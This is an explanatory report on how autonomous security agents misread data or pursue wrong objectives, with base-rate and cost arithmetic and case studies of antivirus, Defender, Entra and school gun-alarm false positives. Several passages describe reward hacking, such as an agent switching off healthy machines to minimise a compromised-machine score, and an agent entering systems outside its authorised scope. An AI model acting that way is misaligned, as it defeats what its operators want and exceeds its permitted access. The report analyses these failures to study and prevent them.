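# How autonomous security agents misread data or pursue the wrong objective

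## Two ways an autonomous security agent goes wrong

An autonomous security agent is software that chooses and carries out security actions without a person approving each one. Most of these agents defend computer networks. They watch a network, decide which activity is hostile and respond with containment, an action that cuts off a suspected threat, such as isolating a computer, locking an account or quarantining a file. Offensive agents also work for the defenders, by breaking into systems to find the weak points before a criminal does. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no single agreed meaning of "autonomous cyber defence" when it surveyed the field with the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. It described the core idea as software that does some of the work of human defenders at the speed of digital attacks.

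Two papers from 1988 proposed that intrusion detection systems, programs that search activity records for signs of a break-in, should one day respond to what they find without supervision, as Axelsson notes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Narrow versions have long been routine. Antivirus programs, for example, quarantine files without asking for approval. Broader versions have come slowly. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) still describes the response to an attack as something that people define and carry out. In *SecODD*, a proposal for governing defensive agents, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) report that security teams are beginning to hand over detection, containment and alert triage (deciding which alerts are real and which need action) to agents, but that fully unattended defence is not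 yet ordinary practice.

### Observing, judging and acting

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes how such an agent works. For example, if hundreds of files on a server are renamed within a minute, the agent's sensors record the change. A component that Kott calls the world state identifier compares this record with patterns the agent has learned and finds that it matches ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment. The match triggers a planner, which selects possible responses from a repertoire and predicts their effects. An action selector checks these proposals against the agent's goals and constraints, rejects those that don't fit, and passes on a plan. The agent executes the plan, monitors the results, adjusts if something goes wrong, and adds the outcome to its stored knowledge. When there is too little time for this process,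 the agent uses simple rules that link a condition directly to an action.

In a conventional security operations centre, an analyst reviews an organisation's alerts and approves the response before it is carried out. The analyst can phone the server's owner and learn that the renaming was planned, or decide that a real infection on one machine does not justify shutting down the payroll system on payday. The first check is about what is happening, and the second is about what the organisation wants done. Both are lost when an agent can act without human approval.

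Human approval can be removed gradually. Kang and colleagues describe an advisory state, in which the agent proposes actions and a person approves them. However good its analysis, an agent in this state is not autonomous in the sense used here. In their reversible automated state, the agent acts immediately, but only if someone can undo the action within a set time, for example by reconnecting an isolated computer to the network minutes later. Their high-impact automated state covers actions such as freezing the account that runs a critical service. People authorise these actions beforehand and review them afterwards. Kang and colleagues also describe a halt state, which suspends the agent.

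In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of a NATO workshop, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) propose an agent that first tries patterns learned in advance, then machine learning on the spot. It turns to a human operator only if neither yields an acceptable decision, and skips that step if no operator can be reached or there is no time to ask. The agent then works out the likely consequences of its options, and if this fails too, it enters a preset fail-safe state. Kott and colleagues could not identify a fail-safe action that suits every case. One candidate is to do nothing, but that can be harmful.

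Kott's argument centres on the danger of letting an agent act. He concedes that good engineering cannot remove this danger, and that an agent may break the computer it defends, disable important software, or corrupt or delete data. He calls such an agent "essentially a robot that, by necessity, must be given a chain saw". He weighs this risk against the losses that follow if the agent does nothing while an intruder works, and concludes that people should accept such agents where the advantages outweigh the harm, though he admits that this answer is "not fully comforting".

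He also rejects relying on a human supervisor to step in at the critical moment. He compares such a supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian appears, but is out of practice and probably slower than the machine. He argues that network defence is even harder for the human, because there is too much data and events are too brief for people to follow. He would have people shape the agent through its goals, training data and tests before deployment, then make unhurried corrections to its goals and examples afterwards.

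This case for autonomy depends heavily on its setting. Kott describes a vehicle or an industrial robot with no security expert on board, where malware has already cut or faked the link to any remote centre. In an office network with a night shift and a working telephone, a delay of a few minutes may do little harm. The harm from acting should be compared with the harm from not acting in both settings, but the amounts differ.

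### Misreadings and wrong objectives

A misreading is a false belief that an agent draws from data and acts on. A "belief" here is whatever the software computes as true, such as a label, a probability or a line in a language model's working notes. The most common misreading in security is the false positive, in which the agent labels legitimate activity malicious. In a false negative, the agent labels malicious activity legitimate and so leaves an intruder alone. A wrong objective is a goal, reward or score the agent pursues that differs from what its operators want.

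Misreading data and pursuing the wrong objective can look the same from outside, because either can lead an agent to take a healthy server offline. Investigators can tell them apart by asking whether the agent's conduct would become acceptable if its false belief were corrected and everything else stayed the same. If so, the fault was a misreading, but if the correctly informed agent would still do the harmful thing, the fault lies in its objective.

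The test draws on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. In some, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, and the results are harmful even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In others, the objective is correct and the system would behave well with perfect beliefs, but it learned from too little or poor data. In a third group, which the paper places between these, the designer can judge any given case correctly, for instance by asking a person, but it is impractical to do this often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few answers it gets. Removing human approval makes a security agent more prone to this third kind of accident.

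Kang and colleagues give a clear hypothetical example of a misreading. An agent sees mass file-renaming on a critical application server, so it isolates the server, ends the users' sessions and freezes the service's account. The activity was an approved bulk migration, and the containment takes down a service that customers were using. If the agent had known about the migration, it would have had no reason to act. Operators could check this by replaying the same logs with the approved change added.

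An agent can pursue the wrong objective even when it reads its data correctly. Kott and colleagues describe a defensive program driven by a score, such as minimising the number of compromised machines. That score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the operators want, which is a network that is both safe and in use. A network with every machine switched off would score very well. An agent that switched off healthy machines for this reason could have accurate beliefs about them, so correcting its beliefs would not prevent the mistake.

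Proxies are hard to avoid. A learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical objective, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out, and people have never been good at translating what they want into one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls the behaviour a designer has in mind the "ideal specification", and the version actually built into the system the "design specification". A poor translation leaves a gap between them. Goodhart's law, which the 2025 paper's title refers to, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of threats blocked may be a fair indication of a security team's work as long as nobody tries to raise it, but an agent that tries to raise it can do so by blocking things that were never threats. Raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

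Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose reward includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising this incomplete reward without limit drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The model is abstract, and no real security agent optimises without limit, but the result still gives a reason to doubt that a score covering most of what matters will produce most of the benefit. They also found that outcomes can improve if the reward refers to the full state of the world, or if the person can revise it over time. Such revision resembles the unhurried correction of goals that Kott recommends.

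The two failures need different repairs. Better sensors, fresher records of planned changes and more training examples reduce misreadings, but they don't help with a wrong objective. A more accurate agent may even pursue a bad score more effectively.

Some failures involve both a misreading and a wrong objective. Suppose an agent wrongly takes one server for infected and isolates the whole department around it, because its score ignores lost working hours. Correcting the belief would keep the department online this time, but the agent would overreact in the same way to the next real infection. Or suppose a detector's training penalised missed attacks heavily but hardly penalised false positives. Each wrong label is a misreading, but the training score produced many of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a much broader study of AI risk, advises investigators to trace a failure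 to specification, learning, execution or the interaction among them before they blame the objective. One reason it gives is that a trained system does not necessarily pursue the criterion it was trained on, so its objective can be wrong even if the written score is flawless.

An agent's scope is the systems it is authorised to access and the actions it is authorised to take. An agent that enters a system outside its scope because it mistakenly believes the system is in scope has misread its data. If it would have entered even knowing that the system was out of scope, its objective is wrong. An investigator needs evidence of what the agent believed at the time to distinguish the two cases, and a log of its actions alone may not provide that.

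### Base rates and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious, is tiny on a normal network.

Take 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore raises 99 true alarms. The legitimate events number 999,900, and 0.1% of them comes to about 1,000 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 99 out of roughly 1,099, or about 9%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the share of legitimate events wrongly flagged, Bayes' theorem gives:

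precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

People who hear "99% accurate" tend to expect a figure near 99%, and this neglect of the base rate is the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a few dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has perhaps two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions would have 58% true alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits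 a detector far more than the ability to spot attacks does.

The million-event example supports his point. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 99 would leave precision at about 9%, but cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 50%.

Axelsson found that several detectors from the late 1990s had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed, while a few came close to meeting it. Those measurements are too old to describe current products, and he estimated his base rate without field data, but the arithmetic still holds. He expected the problem to grow because faster computers produce more records and attacks were unlikely to increase at the same pace.

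He worried that analysts would learn to ignore alarms and miss real attacks as a result. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most people lose all faith in a device well before half its alarms are false, though he found no such experiments in computer security. An agent without an approval step fails differently. If its rule is to contain whatever the detector flags, it keeps acting on false alarms and carries out about 1,000 wrong containments along with the 99 right ones.

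*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies", which replace this choice with a decision about how long to wait before acting.

### When to act on a doubtful alarm

Automatic containment can be the right choice even when precision is low, depending on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm reflects a real attack, C_FP the cost of containing legitimate activity (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of letting a real attack run (a false negative). Assume for now that containing a real attack costs nothing and prevents the whole loss.

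If the agent contains, it pays only when the activity was legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it holds back, it pays only when the attack was real, and the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Containment is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN. Rearranged, the rule is to contain when:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack costs 20 times as much as a wrong containment, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The alarms in the example are true 9% of the time, so the agent should act on them, although 91% of its actions will hit legitimate activity. If a missed attack costs only 5 times as much, the threshold rises to 1/6, or 16.7%, and the agent should leave the same alarms alone. The totals for all 1,099 alarms, counted in units of one wrong containment, show the same thing:

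| Cost of a missed attack, in wrong containments | Threshold for *p* | Cost of containing every alarm | Cost of containing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | about 1,000 | 1,980 |
| 10 | 9.1% | about 1,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 16.7% | about 1,000 | 495 |

Acting breaks even when a missed attack does just over 10 times as much harm as a wrong containment. An organisation that cannot say whether its own ratio is 5 or 20 does not know whether its agent should act at all.

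The rule also complicates the idea of a misreading. An agent that correctly estimates a 9% chance of attack, and contains the suspected threat because the cost ratio is 20 to 1, will usually disrupt something legitimate. It would not have acted had it known the truth, so the test counts each such case as a misreading, even though the harm is an expected result of a sound policy. The costs are part of the objective. If the designers had entered 20 to 1 when the organisation's real ratio was 5 to 1, the agent would be pursuing the wrong objective with an accurate estimate of the risk.

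*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) puts the same comparison into a decision tree, in which a defender decides whether to respond after seeing an alarm or no alarm. The defender should respond when the probability of an attack is above 1/(1 + C), where C is the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a false alarm. The base rate comes from a 1998 trial sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a simulated air force network had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions in one day. With C at 500, the best setting for one detector caught 72% of intrusions and wrongly flagged 0.015% of legitimate sessions. About one alarm in four would then be true, far above the 0.2% threshold, so responding to an alarm is clearly right.

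In their tree, the best action can also be the same whether or not the detector raises an alarm. With the same C, if more than about 0.7% of sessions were intrusions, the defender would lose least by treating every session as an attack. If fewer than about 7 in 100 million were intrusions, the defender should ignore every alarm. The whole result depends on the ratio of 500, which was an assumption.

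Good figures for these costs are scarce because, as Ulvila and Gaffney note, companies are reluctant to share them. They recommend that each organisation estimate its own by working through the steps of its response. A false positive takes up staff time and slows or stops users' work. A missed attack does damage until it is discovered, and staff must then restore the system. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which presents a design for a defensive agent, observes that early action can be disruptive, while its benefit is invisible when it prevents an attack. Complaints about a wrongly isolated laptop, by contrast, reach the help desk the same morning. Both costs also vary from machine to machine, and an action that can be reversed in minutes has a lower threshold than one that takes a day to undo, so a single threshold for a whole network will be wrong for much of it.

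The threshold assumes that containment prevents the whole loss, which is optimistic because an intruder may have already copied the data or may hold a second account. If containment prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + *e* × C_FN). At a ratio of 20 to 1, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1% if containment prevents only half the loss. That is slightly above the precision in the example, so acting on those alarms is no longer justified.

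The table also treats errors as independent, so that 1,000 wrong containments cost 1,000 times as much as one. That is reasonable if the errors affect unrelated machines on unrelated days. Kott and colleagues describe a hypothetical network where errors are linked. Each gateway learns to reduce its performance when traffic from one source surges, which is sensible for a single gateway. But if all of them do this, they slow down together in an emergency, when they are needed most. When an error affects many machines at once, each false positive costs more because the others have happened too, so a threshold calculated for one machine is too low.

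## Antivirus and account protection acting on false alarms

Antivirus software compares the files on a computer with signatures, which are patterns that its vendor has extracted from known malware. When a file matches, the program immediately deals with it, usually by deleting or quarantining it. The vendor sends the same signatures to all its customers, often every day. If one signature matches a harmless file, every computer that holds the file can suffer the same false positive within hours. Such simultaneous failures, which Kott and colleagues imagined for a network's gateways, have happened with antivirus software.

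### McAfee and a core Windows file, 2010

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee released a faulty update to its antivirus program for businesses (eSchool News, *McAfee antivirus program freezes school computers*, 2010). Update 5958 contained a new signature for the virus W32/Wecorl.a that also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate part of Windows, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. According to the message users saw, reproduced in Bruneau's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (2010), the scanner had found the virus, failed to clean the file and denied access to it. On many machines the program then quarantined or deleted svchost.exe.

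Windows keeps many background services in library files, which cannot run by themselves, so a program called Svchost.exe loads them. According to Microsoft's *A description of Svchost.exe in Windows XP Pro*, it reads a list of services from the Windows settings database at startup, and several copies can run at once, each hosting a group of services. Networking relies on services of this kind, and so does the remote procedure call (RPC) service, through which parts of Windows call on one another. A computer without Svchost.exe lost all of them. *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (Newton, 2010) relayed a Microsoft alert that listed three possible results: the computer shut down after an RPC error, kept running without a network connection, or crashed to a blue error screen. Many machines restarted, hit the same error and restarted again.

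Large organisations managed McAfee's program through a central console that pushed updates to every computer. Bruneau reported that the console seemed to have spread the bad update faster, and that it could not undo the error because the affected computers could no longer be reached over the network. McAfee issued a corrected update the same day, but correcting the signature did not restore svchost.exe.

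McAfee's repair instructions, reprinted in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), began with a warning not to restart any computer that had reported the virus. A running computer might still have svchost.exe in memory, but a restarted one would have to load it from disk. A technician had to download a repair tool on a healthy computer, carry it to each affected one on a USB stick or CD, and run it there, in Windows' safe mode if necessary. The tool first suppressed the faulty detection so that the scanner would not remove the file again. It then looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe in two Windows folders and, failing that, in quarantine. Some computers had also lost the use of their USB ports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. One of Bruneau's readers repaired computers remotely with a script that ran at startup,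 but this worked only where svchost.exe was still in place.

According to Associated Press' *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk, reboots PCs* (2010), Rhode Island Hospital sent emergency patients without traumas elsewhere and postponed some elective surgery. The article also quotes the hospital's spokeswoman as saying that backup procedures kept patient care going. The Kansas City police and the University of Kansas Hospital also reported trouble, according to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010). Criminals added to the damage by filling search results for the repair with links to fake security software.

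McAfee never published a count of affected computers. It said less than half of one per cent of its business customers were affected, while outside guesses ran as high as 300,000 computers. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports that the chief executive of Solera Networks, a forensics firm helping with the clean-up, said one US multinational had 50,000 computers restarting repeatedly. He estimated half an hour of manual work per computer, which implies 25,000 hours of labour at that company. Nobody appears to have checked his figures independently.

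On the day of the release, McAfee said the update had passed its quality testing, according to eWeek. The next day it blamed a recent change to its test environment. Jason (2010), in *Follow-up*, worked in IT at an organisation that lost thousands of computers, and a month later he heard a McAfee engineer explain the change. Another engineer had altered the test environment to match a government defence customer's systems, and nobody had restored the standard configuration, so the tests missed the conflict with Windows XP Service Pack 3. McAfee also had no quick way to withdraw an update once it had reached the company's mirror servers. This account is second-hand, but it fits McAfee's public statements. If this account is right, people also misread data when they took a pass in an unrepresentative test as evidence that the update was safe.

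The software misread a clean svchost.exe as infected because its virus signature was wrong. But the response would have been dangerous even if the file had carried the virus, because quarantining svchost.exe disables Windows and leaves the organisation without a working computer.

### Defender's deleted shortcuts, 2023

Office documents can contain macros, small programs that run inside the document. Attackers write macros that call Windows functions directly, for example to start other programs. *Faulty Microsoft Defender ASR Rule Deletes Shortcuts on Windows* (Constantinescu, 2023) describes an optional rule in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, that is meant to stop malicious macros from making these calls. The rule blocks the calls when set to block mode, but only records what it would have blocked when set to audit mode.

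On 13 January 2023, a Defender update introduced a faulty detection pattern for this rule. The pattern matched Windows shortcuts, the small files that point to programs, and Defender deleted them from desktops, taskbars and Start menus. The programs generally stayed on the disk, but users lost the normal way of opening them. Maruccia later wrote in *Microsoft Defender flagged legit URLs as malicious* that Defender had also removed executable files. In notices republished by the reseller AppRiver (2023), Microsoft described a narrower problem, in which some programs gave errors because they depended on the location of a missing shortcut.

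Microsoft said the problem began at 08:51 UTC and released a corrected update at 18:03, about nine hours later. The update stopped further deletions but did not restore the lost shortcuts. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), published the next day, gave Microsoft's customers recovery steps. By 23 January the recovery script had reached its fifth version. It retrieved shortcuts from Windows' automatic backup copies where these existed and recreated others from a list of programs. Administrators could add missing programs to the list by hand. Microsoft said it could recreate Start menu links for only "a significant sub-set" of the affected applications. Some users had trouble with the official scripts and wrote their own, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*.

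Computers running the rule in audit mode could receive the same faulty pattern, but they lost no shortcuts, because Defender could act on a match only in block mode. Microsoft therefore suggested that administrators switch to audit mode while they waited for the correction, although the rule would then no longer stop malicious macros.

In both the McAfee and Defender cases, the customers harmed were those who had chosen stricter protection. McAfee said businesses were unaffected if they had left "Scan Processes on Enable" off, which was the default. In the 2023 Defender case, customers who had not put the macro rule in block mode were safe. A setting that lets security software examine or do more also gives a faulty rule more chances to cause harm.

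Microsoft promised better testing, faster detection of such problems, and changes to keep the rule from removing files it was never meant to scan. The rule concerned macros in Office documents, but it had been able to delete shortcuts to any program on the computer, which was much more than its purpose required.

### False warnings about links, and a later quarantine

Two months after the deletions, Defender made another widespread error when it flagged legitimate web addresses, including Zoom and Google links, as malicious. The error came from additions to Safe Links, a service that checks links for Microsoft's business customers. Administrators received a surge of high-severity emails warning that someone had clicked a potentially malicious link. TechRadar's *Watch out* reports that Microsoft confirmed users could still open the links. Microsoft ended the false alerts by reversing the additions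 and had no files to restore.

The January error destroyed something on the user's computer, whereas the March error took up administrators' time. Some of the March alerts were harder to dismiss because they did not display their details properly, so an administrator checking whether a Zoom link was dangerous might find the evidence missing. Repeated errors of this kind can also lead people to ignore warnings, as Axelsson feared. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* describes another case, in which Defender raised false alerts about links to Google Search.

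In May 2026 Defender again acted on a false alarm when an update labelled two root certificates as a severe trojan, malware that poses as something harmless, and quarantined them, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026). A root certificate is a record that Windows trusts as a starting point when it checks the identity of a website or the publisher of a program. Both belonged to DigiCert, a company that issues such credentials. Appdated's *Fehlalarm im Windows Sicherheitssystem* (2026) notes that they come preinstalled on nearly every modern Windows system and warns that removing them could cause browser warnings, blocked programs and failed updates, but does not report that any of these happened.

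Microsoft had not explained the error when iTnews reported it. Security researchers suspected a connection with a recent theft at DigiCert. Attackers had infected an employee's computer, stolen initialisation codes, used them to obtain 60 certificates for signing software, and signed malware with some of those certificates. The two root certificates were not involved in the theft. A detection signature meant for the misused certificates may have also matched the legitimate roots above them, but this is a guess. The researcher Florian Roth noted that DigiCert had revoked the last of the stolen certificates more than ten days before Defender began to remove the roots.

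The repair in 2026 was far easier than the earlier ones because a corrected update also restored the certificates. In 2010, quarantine often held a usable copy of svchost.exe too, but the disabled computers could not download a fix to restore it. Whether an automatic action can be reversed therefore depends partly on what it disables. If the missing DigiCert certificates had stopped Defender from updating, technicians might again have had to visit each computer.

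iTnews also reports a superficially similar problem that was not a misreading. In April 2026 Microsoft added certain versions of a driver, a low-level component used by backup programs, to a list that Windows refuses to load. Several backup products then failed to open their backup images. The blocked versions really did contain a serious security flaw, so Windows had classified them correctly. The harm came from the decision that removing the flaw justified the disruption, or from a failure to foresee the disruption, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented it.

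### Entra's account lockouts, 2025

Microsoft Entra ID handles sign-ins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud software. It estimates the risk that an attacker controls each account and can block users whose accounts look compromised. In April 2025 it locked out legitimate users at many organisations because it had wrongly flagged their credentials as leaked.

The error apparently began with a real security lapse at Microsoft. When a user signs in, the application receives a refresh token, which lets it keep the user signed in without asking for the password again. An attacker who copies the token may be able to use the account, so Microsoft normally logs only information about refresh tokens, not the tokens themselves. On 18 April it discovered that it had been logging the actual tokens of a small percentage of users. It corrected the logging and invalidated those tokens as a precaution.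 According to a Microsoft support statement in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), the invalidation "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft added that it had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

The same article traces one lockout through the audit log. At 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April, an automatic Microsoft process installed an application called MACE Credential Revocation in the author's organisation. At 05:01 it changed the start date for valid refresh tokens on the author's account, which cancelled the older tokens and forced a new sign-in. Entra listed the account as risky because of "leaked credentials", and the author could not get into Teams, Microsoft's messaging program.

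Administrators often cancel tokens after an attacker steals credentials, so a cancellation is normally reasonable evidence of theft. In this case, Microsoft had cancelled the tokens as a precaution. If its statement is accurate, Entra's risk system mistook traces of Microsoft's own maintenance for signs of an attack. This explanation is partly an inference, because the statement does not identify the exact record that triggered the alerts. Kang and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware, but here a single company ran both the maintenance and the detector.

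The date and cause of the lockout remain unsettled. Microsoft dated the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, but the audit log shows the lockout at matching hours on 19 April, so Microsoft may have given the wrong date. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* places more of the blame on the newly launched MACE application, which checks whether scrambled copies of users' passwords appear in leaked collections. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that Microsoft gave users conflicting explanations. Administrators objected that the affected accounts had passwords used nowhere else. That is evidence against a real leak, but it fits either a faulty new application or badly handled token invalidation. These two explanations could both be true, since Microsoft may have used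 the new application to cancel the tokens.

The blocked author reset the password, which Entra always accepts as proof that the owner has dealt with a leak. The reset restored access but did not correct the original error, as the password had probably never leaked. The author suspected a false positive from the start but decided not to risk ignoring the warning, particularly as Microsoft's service health page showed no fault. The lockout may have offered little protection. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that leaked passwords are not a huge problem for accounts with strong multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. A missed leak does less harm to such accounts, so blocking them should require a higher probability that the password has leaked.

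### Why one bad rule can cost so much

A false-positive rate is an average, so it is the same whether a thousand errors are spread over several years or all occur on one morning. When a shared cause makes errors occur together, the rate does not show how many could happen at once.

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 computers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a false positive that disables it. The organisation loses an average of 10 computers a day. If the errors are independent, most days are close to that average, and it loses about 21 on the worst day in 1,000. If every error instead comes from a bad update that reaches all the computers at once, the organisation loses none on 999 days out of 1,000 and all 10,000 on the remaining day. The average loss and the false-positive rate are the same in both cases.

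Most real systems fall between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of computers, *p* the daily chance of an error on each, and *ρ* the correlation between the errors on any two computers, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that all the computers fail together. The standard deviation of the daily loss, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is:

√( *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] )

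| Correlation *ρ* | Average loss per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 computers | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 computers | 32 |
| 1 | 10 computers | 316 |

A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of computers makes the daily loss ten times as variable as it would be if the computers were independent, because the small correlations add up over about 50 million pairs.

Correlated errors increase the total harm as well as the variability, because computers have to queue for repair. At the 2010 estimate of half an hour per computer, 20 technicians each working eight hours a day could repair 320 computers daily. If the errors are independent, the 10 computers affected each day need five hours of labour in total and return to use the same day, so the organisation loses at most about 10,000 computer-days of work over 1,000 days. If all 10,000 computers fail at once, the last one waits 31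 working days and the average wait is about 16 days. The total loss is then roughly 156,000 computer-days, about 16 times as much at the same false-positive rate. This total excludes the further harm when a hospital ward has no working computer left.

The round figure of one bad update every 1,000 days is close to experience. Jason estimated that McAfee, which released updates almost daily, had made one error on this scale in about four years, or roughly one in 1,500 updates. IEEE Spectrum mentioned another false-positive problem in 2008, so the true rate may have been higher. McAfee said the error affected less than half of one per cent of its business customers, but that average obscures the harm to individual customers, one of which had 50,000 computers disabled.

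Correlated reports also provide evidence unavailable to an agent on a single computer. When thousands of computers report the same virus in the same file within minutes of an update, a faulty signature is a much more likely explanation than it would be for a single report. A fast-spreading worm could produce a similar pattern, but the pattern is still a reason to pause before removing a system file everywhere. In the Entra case, Office 365 for IT Pros saw one blocked account and learned only later that other organisations had the same problem. Microsoft could see the alerts across all of them.

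### Crashes that resemble false positives

The best-known failure of a security update, CrowdStrike's, did not involve a false alarm. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update intended to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows computers began to restart repeatedly, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

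Falcon had not labelled any healthy file malicious, although to users the crash looked much like the McAfee failure of 2010. CrowdStrike traced it to a combination of shortcomings, most prominently a mismatch in the number of inputs (The Hacker News, 2024). The new detection content referred to one more input than the software supplied. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Falcon's code failed while handling the update; it had not mistakenly detected an attack or pursued a bad score.

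Defender had a milder failure of this kind in August 2026, when scans crashed with memory errors until Microsoft released a corrected update, according to SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved*. A faulty update can cause crashes or misreadings on many computers at once, and releasing updates in stages limits both. A list of protected system files could have protected svchost.exe in 2010, but it would not have prevented the 2024 crashes.

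## A school gun alarm and the limits of human review

McAfee's scanner, Defender and Entra all acted before anyone had checked their output. Having a person check first, the obvious remedy, does not always prevent harm. In October 2025, reviewers for a Maryland school district's gun-detection cameras caught a false alarm within two minutes, but armed police still handcuffed a 16-year-old over it.

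### The alarm at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches the footage from a building's existing security cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes how the district uses it. The software raises an alert when an object looks enough like a firearm. Trained staff in the district's safety department then either validate the alert and notify the county police, or cancel it, after which nobody should do anything more. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". This arrangement is the advisory state that Kang and colleagues describe, so the incident shows how human approval, which autonomous agents lack, can fail.

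Omnilert's staff looked at the picture before the district did. A company spokesperson said the picture closely resembled a gun and that the company had verified and forwarded it within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, the student was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a lift home from football practice, and he had a bag of crisps. The district published most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The number of recipients comes from Maryland's Inspector General for Education, whose findings The Baltimore Banner reported.

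| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes to 15 people, 5 in the school system and 10 in the county police |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
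| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came, and officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* instead reports that police detained all four but searched only one. Police found no gun.

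The cancellation came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was also notified of the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The principal told investigators that she opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after she had tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her officers had already cleared the grounds.

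The principal then told the resource officer about the alarm, he told the precinct, and patrol officers responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The cancellation had not gone through this chain. The principal may have expressed more doubt than the report did. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that she wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, her doubt was not passed on to the patrol officers.

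The students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation, whereas the district says she did not know about it. No court has ruled on this. If the district is right, she thought the alert was still active, and a visible cancellation would probably have stopped her. If the lawyer is right, better notices would not have helped, because the problem was who could send police to the school after the reviewers had rejected the alert.

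### The detector's error and the lost correction

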